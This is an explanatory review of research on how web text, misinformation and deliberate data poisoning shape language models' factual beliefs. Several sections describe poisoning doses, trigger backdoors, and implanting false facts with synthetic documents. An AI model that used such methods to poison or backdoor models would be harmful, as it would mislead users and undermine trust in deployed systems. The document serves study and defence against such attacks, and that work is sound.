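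"Web" here includes news articles, social media, forums, blogs, shopping sites and almost any other kind of web page. A large share of web text might contain many Reddit threads or none, so the result is not specific to social platforms.

The measure was also indirect, because many developers had not published a full breakdown of their training data. Liu and colleagues had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt, then used GPT-4o-mini to sort the texts by type. For models trained on three public corpora, the share of web-like text in a model's output had a correlation of 0.92 with the share in its corpus. That supports the method, but for most of the 92 models the web share is still an estimate from their output.

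The association seems modest. The analysis predicted each model's score with decision trees, so it does not give a fixed number of points lost for each extra 10% of web text, but how much the added features improved its predictions is a rough guide. Predictions of TruthfulQA scores based only on model size and the amount of training text were off by an average of 2.75 percentage points. Adding the web share and four other features reduced the average error to 2.29 points, so the web share can account for only part of an improvement of less than half a point.

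This correlation could arise in several ways without web text making models less truthful. Developers who use less web text replace it with something else, such as books, code or text written by other models, and the replacement could be what helps. Common choices of data and model design also change together over time, so models with less web text may differ in other ways that affect truthfulness. Developers also choose which models to release, and that selection could contribute to the correlation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their data can suggest causes but not establish them.

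They followed up with a small experiment, training models of 460 million parameters on different mixtures of Dolma's sources, with only ten billion tokens each. Accuracy on TruthfulQA was 28.86% when web text made up 30% of the mixture, 28.40% at 50% and 28.03% at 90%. This order matches the correlation, but the difference between the highest and lowest scores is only about seven of the 817 questions. A second measure, based on the probabilities of true and false answers, was best at 50% web text and worst at 90%. These results are consistent with web text having a small effect or none.

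### Political posts and the detection of false claims

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) compared social media with professional news more directly in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They collected left-leaning, right-leaning and centre text from Reddit and from news outlets, making six corpora of similar size. To avoid creating hateful models, they removed text that a classifier flagged as hate speech.

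They continued pretraining RoBERTa, a 2019 model that predicts missing words in a passage, on these corpora. To test how well the models detect misinformation, they used the original and the four left- and right-leaning versions. They trained each to classify claims as true or false using the same examples from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, so any difference between the versions should come mainly from the political text.

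The original RoBERTa did best, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and on false claims) of 88.8%. The versions trained on left-leaning text scored 88.6% for news and 87.8% for Reddit, while those trained on right-leaning text scored 86.5% for news and 86.0% for Reddit. Training on Reddit rather than news of the same leaning lowered the score by 0.8 points on the left and 0.5 on the right. The gap between left and right was about two points for both news and Reddit, so political leaning mattered more than whether the text came from Reddit.

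The errors also varied with the source of the claim. Models trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting misinformation from right-leaning outlets, but missed more of it from outlets such as CNN and The New York Times. Models trained on right-leaning text showed the opposite pattern. The version trained on left-leaning news scored 93.1% on items from Fox and 96.3% on National Review, but 86.1% on The New York Times and 82.2% on The Guardian. An exception was the right-leaning Washington Times, on which it scored only 82.4%.

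Two of the items show how this works. One quoted Donald Trump as saying that crime was reaching record levels, and both models trained on right-leaning text wrongly classified it as true. The other quoted Bernie Sanders as saying that people in Flint, Michigan, paid three times as much for poisoned water as he paid for clean water in Vermont, and both models trained on left-leaning text classified it as true. The original RoBERTa classified both items as false, as the fact-checkers had.

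Partisan text can therefore change which false claims a model accepts even when overall accuracy changes little, and a test that reports only the average would not show most of this change. When Feng and colleagues combined the partisan models' predictions, accuracy rose to 90.9%, above the original model's. The models made different mistakes, so combining their predictions corrected some of them.

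This experiment comes closest of the four to comparing platforms, but it tested classification rather than how a model answers questions. RoBERTa is also far smaller than current chatbots. It is not yet known whether political posts produce the same pattern in a large model's own statements. Reddit text moved RoBERTa's answers on social issues further than news did, by an average of 1.6 points versus 0.6 on a scale from −10 to 10, but those questions were about values rather than facts.

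### The results from 4chan

Training on low-quality posts may not always make a model less truthful. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, trained the open model GPT-J further on more than three years of posts from the politics section of 4chan, an anonymous message board with a reputation for abuse and conspiracy theories. The resulting model, GPT-4chan, readily produced offensive text, but Kilcher reported that it scored higher on the TruthfulQA benchmark than both GPT-J and the much larger GPT-3.

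That result counts against a simple rule that bad sources produce untruthful models, but it is weak evidence that 4chan improves factual accuracy. A model scores well on TruthfulQA by rejecting common misconceptions, and the benchmark's true answers begin with a negation more often than its false ones. Training on a board where people constantly contradict one another might make a model more likely to deny claims without adding to its knowledge, though this explanation is speculative. A better test would use claims that circulate on 4chan, including true ones that its users tend to reject.

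In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of about one billion parameters on an ordinary web corpus with different amounts of 4chan text added. Models trained with a moderate amount of 4chan text developed a more distinct internal representation of toxic language. When the team adjusted that representation during text generation, these models produced less toxic output than similar models trained without 4chan text.

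Longpre and colleagues found that filtering toxic text out of a corpus made their models generate less toxic language but also made them worse at recognising it. Exposure to false posts might similarly help a model recognise false claims. However, the toxicity result may not carry over, because an insult is often recognisable from its wording, while a false statement about a vaccine can look exactly like a true one.

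## How much false text does it take to change a model's answers?

To measure the effect of false text, researchers need to know exactly which false statements a model has learned from. So they usually write or collect the statements themselves, add them to a training set, and compare the trained model with a copy trained on the true versions. The amount of false text that had a measurable effect ranges from 0.001% of the training text to more than half of it. Much of this variation comes from differences in what researchers measured and how late in training they added the false text.

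### A game that turns answers into decisions

Tian and Rizoiu further trained eight open models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on short statements about capital cities. For some countries they added 1,000 statements that named either the true capital or a false one, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The true and false versions had the same number of statements, in the same order and with the same sentence patterns.

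This matching matters because further training of any kind can damage a model. When Tian and Rizoiu taught Qwen3.5-9B a false capital for Spain, its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell by 4.4 points. The copy taught the true capital lost 4.1 points, so the falsehood accounted for little of the drop.

Each model took two tests. The first, a direct probe, compared the probabilities the model gave to the true and false capitals. The second was a game that never appeared in training. Its board had eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. The model answered seven questions, each asking whether the country's capital was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule then picked the card that best fit the answers.

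Each card has a different pattern of seven yes-or-no answers, and any two patterns differ in four places, so the rule picks the right card even if one answer is wrong. It usually picks the false capital only if the model's answers match that capital's pattern on at least three of the four questions where it differs from the true capital's. The rule does not learn and is the same for every model, so on a given board only the model's answers can change which card it picks.

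After training on the false statements, the models favoured the false capital in 95.8 to 100% of direct probes. In the game, they chose it on 2.7 to 21.3% of boards, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true statements. Error correction in the game explains only part of the gap between the probes and the game. The smallest model favoured the false capital in every direct probe, but on a single question that separated the two cities, it answered in line with the false capital on 42.4% of boards. Models trained on true statements did so on 27 to 29%.

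The false statements also caused mistakes that did not involve the false capital. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy in the game was 26.4 points lower after training on false statements than after training on true ones (61.7% versus 88.1%), but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. If some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the best match can be a third city.

A model can also pass the direct probe and still make worse decisions. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 in the next larger model.

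In these two models, direct answers seem to depend on the number of false statements relative to true ones. The training set also contained 465 true statements about each country, so the false ones made up 52% of the total at the lower dose and 68% at the higher. The models favoured the false capital in 54.5% of cases at the lower dose and in all cases at the higher. Both doses are far larger than a normal corpus is likely to contain. At the higher dose, false statements made up about 35% of all the training tokens.

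### The bushfire posts

Tian and Rizoiu also used a falsehood that had circulated on Facebook. On 6 January 2020, during Australia's bushfires, police in New South Wales announced that 183 people had faced legal action over fire-related offences, including some who had only received cautions. Police had charged 24 people over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts that month claimed that "183 arsonists were arrested", misstating both the number and the legal action.

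The team trained nine copies of a small Qwen model, three each on the misleading posts, corrected versions of them, and neutral text. The paper calls the model Qwen3.5 in its main text but identifies it as Qwen2.5-1.5B in its appendix. The 100 misleading passages made up 4,500 of the 256,000 training tokens, or 1.76%. The team then gave each copy 12 requests for summaries, opinions or public briefings about the fires. None of the requests contained the false claim.

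The claim that people had been arrested for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers from the copies trained on the misleading posts, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 answered requests that did not mention arson. The claim was most common in public briefings, appearing in seven of nine. Each copy trained on the misleading posts produced it in 2 to 8 of 12 answers, while no copy in the other two groups produced it more than once in 12.

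Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so searching for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers. To find out which part of the posts the model learned the story from, the team wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Each row below covers 12 answers.

| Wording in training | Number in training | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
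|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Charges over alleged deliberately lit fires | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Charges over alleged deliberately lit fires | 183 | 0 | 5 |
| Arrests for arson | 24 | 7 | 0 |
| Arrests for arson | 183 | 8 | 5 |

The models learned the number and the accusation separately. They learned the false story from the words "arrests for arson" even when the number beside them was correct, so the story could remain after the number faded. Tian and Rizoiu compare this to human memory, since people tend to remember the gist of a story longer than its exact figures. Their experiment does not explain why the number faded, but possibly it did because many numbers fit naturally into a sentence about arson arrests, while the accusation stays the same.

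They also followed the number during training by asking how many people police had charged with deliberately lighting fires. The true figure is 24. Early on, 22 of 48 answers from models trained on the misleading posts gave 183. By the end only three did, mostly because the answer had changed to 133. The team then checked whether each answer was above 50 and whether it was above 100, counting each yes as wrong. Wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96, even as 183 became less common. However, models trained on neutral text got 68 of 96 wrong, and no model gave 24 at the end of training. The arrest claims are therefore clearer evidence of harm from the posts than the wrong numbers are.

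### Correcting the facts afterwards

A false belief can persist when training continues on other text. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments with capitals, the number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 after further training on text that left out the affected countries.

Training on the true statements worked much better for direct answers. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had seen false statements in place of true ones, this correction brought the preference for the true capital back to between 96.4 and 100%. But the model's accuracy in the game averaged 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% in the game after the same correction.

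After correction, the model had largely lost the ability to answer the game's questions. It answered "true" about half the time, whether or not that was right. It had not gone back to the false capital, which it chose on only 25 of 825 boards. Before correction, it had scored between 81% and 94% in the game, so the damage appeared during correction, but only in models previously trained on false text.

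This failure occurred in three runs of one small model. When the original training set kept true statements alongside the false ones, correction restored 98.8% of direct preferences, and game accuracy fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. A real corpus usually contains both true and false statements about a well-known fact, so this milder outcome may be a better guide to real training. In Llama and Gemma, correction made decisions worse even in models that had seen no falsehoods, so those runs don't isolate the effect of the false statements.

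Putting the right information in the prompt had a more immediate effect on the bushfire models. When the prompt explained the difference between the legal categories, none of the 12 answers claimed there had been arson arrests.

### Medical misinformation

In 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that a far smaller share of false text could make a model's medical answers more harmful. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government health agency, describes the experiment as a simulated attack on a popular training dataset. The dataset was the Pile, the public corpus from which Longpre and colleagues removed one source at a time.

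The team at NYU Langone made 0.001% of the training data (one part in 100,000) medical misinformation. Harmful answers then increased by 4.8%, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. Clinical reviewers judged the harm without knowing which model had written each passage. NYU Langone describes the increase in the risk of medical harm as significant.

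The tiny percentage is a share of the whole corpus, most of which has nothing to do with medicine, so the same false text would make up a much larger share of the text about one treatment or vaccine. AMPLYFI's *data poisoning the silent threat to medical market intelligence and llms*, a company's article about the study, reports that 27.4% of the medical concepts in the Pile appeared in vulnerable parts of it. These include its Common Crawl pages, which anyone who can publish online might add to.

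An experiment by Tian and Rizoiu helps explain how benchmarks can miss such changes. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents that put the spleen on the right side of the body instead of the left. The model favoured the false version in all 12 direct probes of the spleen's location, but its MMLU score was only 0.2 points below that of a copy trained on correct documents. Only six of the 14,042 MMLU questions mention the spleen. Two of those are about its location, and the model still answered both correctly.

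Alber and colleagues also built a check that compares the medical claims in a model's finished answers with a database of known biomedical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The check can stop some false advice from reaching a user, but it doesn't change the model.

### Do planted beliefs survive post-training?

Commercial chatbots go through post-training, which could remove a false belief before any user sees it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* by pretraining models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Of those tokens, 0.1% promoted one side of each of 50 product comparisons and 50 factual comparisons. In the factual comparisons, the promoted side was always wrong.

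The models still leaned towards the planted answers after post-training. The largest one stated that Texas has a smaller area than California. The paper also reports an effect at 0.001% of tokens, but in that case a hidden trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish. That result does not show that so little text can plant a lasting belief.

Later work suggests that post-training removes more of the effect in larger models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of tokens, it raised the smallest model's preference for the promoted company by 18.6 percentage points, and 7.4 points remained after post-training. In the largest model, post-training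 reduced the increase from 19.0 points to 2.6.

If that trend continued, post-training would remove nearly all of the effect from a large chatbot. But a model with 1.3 billion parameters is small, and Graf and colleagues tested opinions about companies rather than well-established facts. Zhang and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and the strength of planted beliefs, in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

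### How firmly do models hold implanted facts?

A planted belief might also collapse as soon as a user questions it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined this in Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model much larger than those in the pretraining experiments. The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They did this by training the model on 40,000 documents written by another language model. The documents resembled news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and treated the false fact as established.

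The team told the model that it had recently learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the false fact in a four-turn conversation. Most of the implanted beliefs survived both challenges, and the trained model often used details from the documents to defend them. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, letting the model reason for longer before answering made almost no difference.

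Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were weaker. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text stating it. Falsehoods placed only in the prompt were also easier to dislodge than those learned from documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) similarly reports that even when a model was first trained to accept facts supplied in its prompt, its belief in them gave way under repeated challenge.

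Unlike the capital-guessing models, Slocum and colleagues' model used most of its false facts in practical tasks. After learning the false baking temperature, for example, the model could apply it when writing software for an oven. The variety of the training text may explain part of the difference. When Slocum and colleagues made the documents more varied without changing their number, the model's answers to direct questions barely changed, but it used the false fact indirectly much more often. Tian and Rizoiu used only five sentence patterns for their capitals. Their models were also smaller and had seen true statements alongside the false ones, which may explain some of the difference too.

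### Share of the corpus or number of documents?

The experiments differ too much to give a single threshold, but their doses can be compared roughly.

| Experiment | When the false text arrived | Amount of false text | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals | After pretraining | 1,000 sentences per fact | False capital favoured in 95.8–100% of direct probes |
| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfires | After pretraining | 100 passages, 1.76% of tokens | False story in 15 of 36 answers |
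| Slocum and colleagues | After post-training | 2,000–10,000 documents per fact | False belief typically emerged |
| Zhang and colleagues | During pretraining | 0.1% of tokens, for 100 comparisons | Planted preferences survived post-training |
| Graf and colleagues, largest model | During pretraining | 0.001% of tokens, for one comparison | Preference rose 11.2 points, then 2.3 after post-training |
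| Alber and colleagues | During training on the Pile | 0.001% of training data | Harmful answers rose 4.8% |

A small percentage of a training corpus can be a large amount of text. The 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues used was 100 million tokens, or about one million for each comparison if they divided it evenly. Slocum and colleagues' 2,000 to 10,000 documents contained between one and five million tokens. The bushfire passages had only 4,500 tokens in total.

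The number of false documents may matter more than their share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that roughly the same number of documents could plant a hidden response to a trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on far more clean text. This may not hold for false claims about well-known facts, because a larger corpus adds true statements that compete with them, whereas ordinary text is unlikely to contain the trigger.

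Graf and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison for preferences that need no trigger. Promotional text made up 0.01% of the training data for their 65-million-parameter model and 0.001% for their 709-million-parameter model, but each model received somewhat under 300,000 tokens of it. Before post-training, the models' preferences shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points. This supports the view that the absolute count matters, at least where the rest of the corpus contains little text bearing on the preference.

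For familiar facts, the balance between true and false statements seems to matter more. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models on true and false versions of 52 facts, written in styles that included news, forum and social media posts. When 10% of the versions were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. This rose to 27 to 33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. The abstract gives the 55% figure for any share of false versions from half upwards, but the detailed results do not support it at half.

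It is less clear whether common facts are harder to change with false text than obscure ones, as their greater frequency in a corpus would suggest. Slocum and colleagues found that a false fact was easier to implant if the model already gave it a higher probability, and that more documents helped to implant blatantly false ones. But Churina and colleagues saw larger shifts for common, concrete facts than for specialised ones. This may partly be because a model that starts with a strong preference for the true answer has further to move. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) examined the separate question of how long false facts last, and found that models were least likely to forget facts of intermediate novelty.

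The amount of false text needed also depends on when it is introduced, because continual pretraining concentrates it. When Churina and colleagues used only false versions of the facts in continual pretraining, answers began to shift after about 100,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000 per fact. In pretraining from scratch, the same statements would be scattered among billions or trillions of other tokens. Continual pretraining is therefore more like updating an existing chatbot with recent posts than training a new one on old posts.

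### What carries over to ordinary falsehoods

The bushfire study used real Facebook claims, but at a much higher dose than ordinary training data would contain. Reddit supplied 2.9% of the tokens in Dolma, so a single claim would have to fill about 60% of that Reddit text to reach the 1.76% used in the experiment. The misleading passages were also only about 45 tokens each, and Dolma's length filter would have removed Reddit comments that short.

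An effect from ordinary posts looks more plausible when the text is measured in absolute counts. The largest model in Graf and colleagues' study shifted after about 520,000 tokens of promotional text, or roughly 11,500 posts of 45 tokens each. A widely shared rumour could produce that many posts. But far fewer might remain after filtering removes exact copies and short posts, and some of those would deny the rumour or joke about it.

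Researchers also make their false documents agree with one another, whereas uncoordinated errors often differ in their details, so the model divides probability among several false versions. The style of ordinary posts may further weaken the effect of these errors. Slocum and colleagues found that replacing technical language with everyday language somewhat reduced models' belief in the false claims, although changing how credible the people and institutions in the documents seemed had little effect. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, promotional text without chat-style labels had no measurable effect after post-training.

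Ordinary falsehoods may be most likely to change a model's answers when they concern recent events. Slocum and colleagues implanted some false claims about events after the model's training data ended, so it had learned nothing that contradicted them. In a smaller Llama model, a test of internal representations could not distinguish these claims from true statements. Posts about a breaking story often spread before reliable accounts appear, and a developer who trains on them then may have few true statements to counter a rumour. Text collected months later is more likely to include corrections.

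## When sources disagree, does a model learn which to trust?

A corpus often contains contradictory claims, such as a false post and a reference work with the correct fact. If the two versions appear equally often, a model that only copies their frequencies will not favour either. Researchers have looked for other factors that could lead a model to favour one version, such as how errors vary and labels that show where a text came from.

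### Contradictions at equal frequency

For *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems with step-by-step solutions in English. Each problem appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. In one corpus the errors were random, while in another the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule.

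Researchers usually test such models by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer. This overstates any preference for truth, because the wrong answers split the remaining probability. If half the solutions to a sum give the correct answer, 40, and five wrong answers share the other half equally, a model that only copies these frequencies gives 40 a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.1, so 40 is more probable than any single wrong answer.

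Krestnikov's main measure counts every wrong solution that the program generating the errors could have produced:

$$S = \frac{c}{c + f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_n}$$

Here *S* is the correct solution's share, *c* is its probability, and each *f* is the probability of one of the *n* possible wrong solutions.

In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 5 × 0.1) = 0.5, so the apparent preference disappears. A model that only copied frequencies would also score 50% on Krestnikov's corpus, where each problem had one correct and one incorrect solution. The table gives the average share for correct solutions over four training runs.

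| Parameters | Random errors, counting all possible errors | Random errors, counting only the one in the corpus | One consistent false rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to correct solutions, nine points more than their frequency in the corpus would predict. This preference looks three times as large if the only wrong solution counted is the one that appeared in the corpus.

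Small models give some probability to solutions that never appeared in training, and the measure counts these as false, so the smaller models' low figures don't mean that they preferred errors. When Krestnikov trained a 3.5-million-parameter model on a related set of problems with no false solutions, it still scored only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% at 86 million. The measure could therefore hide a small preference for correct solutions in the smaller models.

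The models showed no preference at any size for correct solutions over ones that followed a single consistent false rule. Their scores fell slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter and shorter text tends to have a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the 86-million-parameter model scored 49.3%. The same contrast appeared in models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, which scored 54 to 57% against random errors and 49 to 51% against a consistent false rule.

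The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct. In that case, the correct version scored 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so it isn't clear which properties of a false rule let it compete equally with the correct one.

Frequency still mattered. When 60% of the solutions in the corpus followed the false rule, the model gave the false solution a higher probability in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it did so in 90%. Random errors had less effect, even in large numbers. With four different random errors for each correct solution, the model still gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

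In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov argued that training filters out a false system more strongly when the system takes more information to describe, but has since withdrawn that claim, along with the claim that models of every size prefer correct solutions. In the current version, a false rule that required the model to store 64 constants did no worse than one that required four. The filtering seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error. When a single digit in the problem determined which wrong answer the corpus used, the share for correct solutions dropped to between 43 and 45%. In a model of 474 million parameters, the correct answer still beat that wrong answer by about two to one, so the models may have become less sure of the correct answer without adopting the false one.

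### Scattered mistakes and a shared rumour

Mistakes on social platforms can resemble the random errors. If hundreds of people misremember the year of an event, they will probably give many different years. People who repeat a rumour, such as the claim of mass arson arrests during Australia's bushfires, tell roughly the same story. If the parallel holds, training would slightly weaken the influence of the scattered mistakes, while the rumour's influence would still depend on how often it appears.

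Some of the nine-point advantage may come from the regularity of mathematics. One method gives the correct answer to thousands of problems, so learning it for one problem helps with the others. No such method gives the number of people whom police charged over a fire, so the advantage may be smaller or absent for isolated facts like this.

Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose, using 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. One set of false paragraphs was made with the same substitutions throughout, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text gave the true paragraph a higher probability in only 46 to 49% of comparisons, which supports the result for consistent falsehoods. The corresponding test with random substitutions can't show a preference for truth, because each paragraph has far too many possible false versions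 to count.

### Do accurate writers form a group?

Krestnikov's models had no clues about who had written a solution, but real text has many, including its vocabulary, its formality and the other claims around it. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed that models use such clues to separate true claims from false ones. They suggested that accurate writers share features that a model can detect, so the model learns to represent them as a group, or "persona", and infers from a prompt whether to write as one of them would.

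To test this, they examined Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, as it processed questions from TruthfulQA. A simple classifier used the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer would be truthful before it began answering. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, reached about 65%. This is better than chance but far from reliable, and the classifier may have relied on the style of the questions or on false assumptions in them.

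They then trained Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which covered unrelated facts. Human graders judged 31.7% of its answers truthful before this training and 58.0% after. Training on untruthful answers lowered the share to 6.7%. Training on the same number of ordinary trivia questions didn't help, so practice at answering questions cannot explain the gain.

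Part of this result might come from a shortcut, since many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and a model can improve by learning to say no. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error. Untruthful training lowered it to 30.7%, which is clearer evidence that some general tendency carried over between topics.

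Joshi and colleagues tested the role of the training text more directly with arithmetic. They invented several "agents" and began each equation with the name of the agent who wrote it. Every operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and they chose at random which to call true. In one corpus, some agents used the true meaning of nearly every operator and others used the false one. In the other, each agent was right about some operators and wrong about others, with little overlap.

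The researchers also included new agents whose equations covered only three of the four operators, then tested the model on the fourth. With the first corpus, the model used the operator's true meaning for reliable agents and its false meaning for unreliable ones. With the second corpus, it showed no clear pattern. It gave false answers for the most reliable new agent because the most similar agent in the training data had used the false meaning of that operator.

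Krestnikov's results suggest a limit to the persona account. His models somewhat favoured correct solutions over random errors without any information about authors, so personas aren't necessary for that advantage. Personas also don't make a model favour the truth over a consistent falsehood. In the arithmetic experiment, "true" was only a name for one of two equally regular meanings, and the unreliable agents formed a group just as the reliable ones did. Personas can explain how a model keeps two sets of claims separate, but something else must determine which set it uses when a prompt gives no clue.

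By the same reasoning, a model could learn a separate persona for people on a forum who share a false belief and a style of writing. A question phrased in their style might then lead the model to give their answer. Joshi and colleagues didn't test this with real forums.

The arithmetic model also appeared to compute both the true and the false answer before giving one. Classifiers trained on its activations could recover the true answer in more than 91% of cases and the false answer in more than 79%, whichever kind of agent it was imitating. If large models do the same, post-training could suppress a popular misconception by changing which answer the model selects, without teaching it a new fact. Joshi and colleagues left that question for later work.

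### Learning from a source's record

A model might also learn that a source has been reliable and then absorb more of that source's later claims. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They took facts about famous people and replaced each name with a made-up alias, such as "xyz". They also gave the model short definitions stating whom each alias stood for.

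Every definition began with one of two tags, each representing a different source. The tags were random six-character strings, so they had no meaning before training.

In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and on questions and answers about the aliases. The answers agreed with definitions that carried the reliable tag and contradicted those that carried the unreliable tag. For example, if a reliable definition linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answers described "xyz" as a queen. An unreliable definition might link "abc" to Socrates while the answers said that "abc" had lived in the UK.

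In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases for other people. Some definitions carried the reliable tag and others the unreliable one, but this time the training data included no questions and answers to show which were correct. When later asked about the new aliases, the model answered in line with the definition more often if that definition had carried the reliable tag.

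The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs with different random tags. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the tag affected how much it used a definition when answering questions. The effect became noticeable in models with about one billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. It also appeared in Llama 2 7B.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also gave some of the new definitions a third tag that the model had never encountered. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag. In that test, the first stage seems to have taught the model to discount the unreliable tag without giving the reliable one any extra weight. The researchers say they are unsure how to explain this. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the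 reliable tag than with the new one.

A source's good record can also make a model more likely to learn its errors. In another experiment, one tag marked correct definitions 95% of the time, and the other marked false definitions 95% of the time. The model absorbed the reliable tag's false definitions more than the unreliable tag's correct ones. If the same happens in pretraining, a mistake on a usually accurate site could have more influence than a correction on a site with a poor record.

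That remains speculative, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial datasets, and real documents rarely open with a fixed tag that indicates their accuracy. They also warn that a model could learn to trust the wrong sources. A conspiracy theory with many supporters might look reliable because many other documents agree with it.

### When useless text crowds out facts

A source can affect what a model knows even if nothing in it is false. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts a model could store when most of its training text was useless. They generated short biographies of fictional people, with details such as birth dates, universities and employers, and estimated how many bits of this information each model stored per parameter.

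For every token of useful biography, the model also trained on seven tokens of junk. The junk consisted of biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other fictional people, so large that most of them never appeared. Each useful biography appeared 100 times. The model's capacity for useful facts fell by as much as a factor of 20 compared with training on the useful text alone.

The experiment can't show whether exposure to misinformation makes a model believe it. The junk was useless rather than false, it didn't contradict the useful biographies, and the researchers tested only how much of the useful information the model retained.

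Repeating the useful biographies more often made up for much of the damage. With 300 exposures, capacity was a third of what it had been with 100 exposures and no junk, and with 1,000 exposures it was about three-quarters of that level. Junk that repeated information about the same 1,000 people did no harm. Much everyday chatter on social platforms is closer to the harmful kind, because it contains details about strangers that never come up again. Constantly repeated jokes would take up less of a model's capacity, but repetition also makes a model learn false claims.

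Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the damage from junk by putting the same special token at the start of every useful biography and leaving the junk unmarked. With 100 exposures, capacity then fell by a factor of two instead of 20, and with 300 exposures it matched the capacity reached with 100 exposures and no junk. Nobody told the model that the token marked useful text. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph, and suggest that developers could label a whole corpus with web addresses.

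### Training with web addresses

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) point out in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that developers normally discard a document's source information before pretraining. A model that reads a copied Reddit post must then infer its origin from the text. Keeping the URL as a source label takes little extra work, since most web corpora already record it, and the URL could also help trace an answer to its source.

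Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested this on real web text. Their method, MeCo, puts the site's name, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before each document for the first 90% of pretraining. It drops these labels for the last 10% so that the model also works without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, the same as a model trained without labels on 240 billion tokens, so the labels reduced the data needed for that score by a third.

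When Gao and colleagues hashed the addresses, replacing each with its own random string, the average was again 56.7%, so the gain didn't depend on the names themselves. A model can't tell from a random string that a document comes from an encyclopedia, but it can still learn which documents share an address. Labels with only the last part of the address, such as "org", raised the average less, to 56.2%.

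Hashing rules out that the model relied on an address's reputation, but it doesn't show whether the model learned which groups were more accurate. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to give more weight to useful sources, or that the labels may only have helped it organise what it learned, without any judgement of quality.

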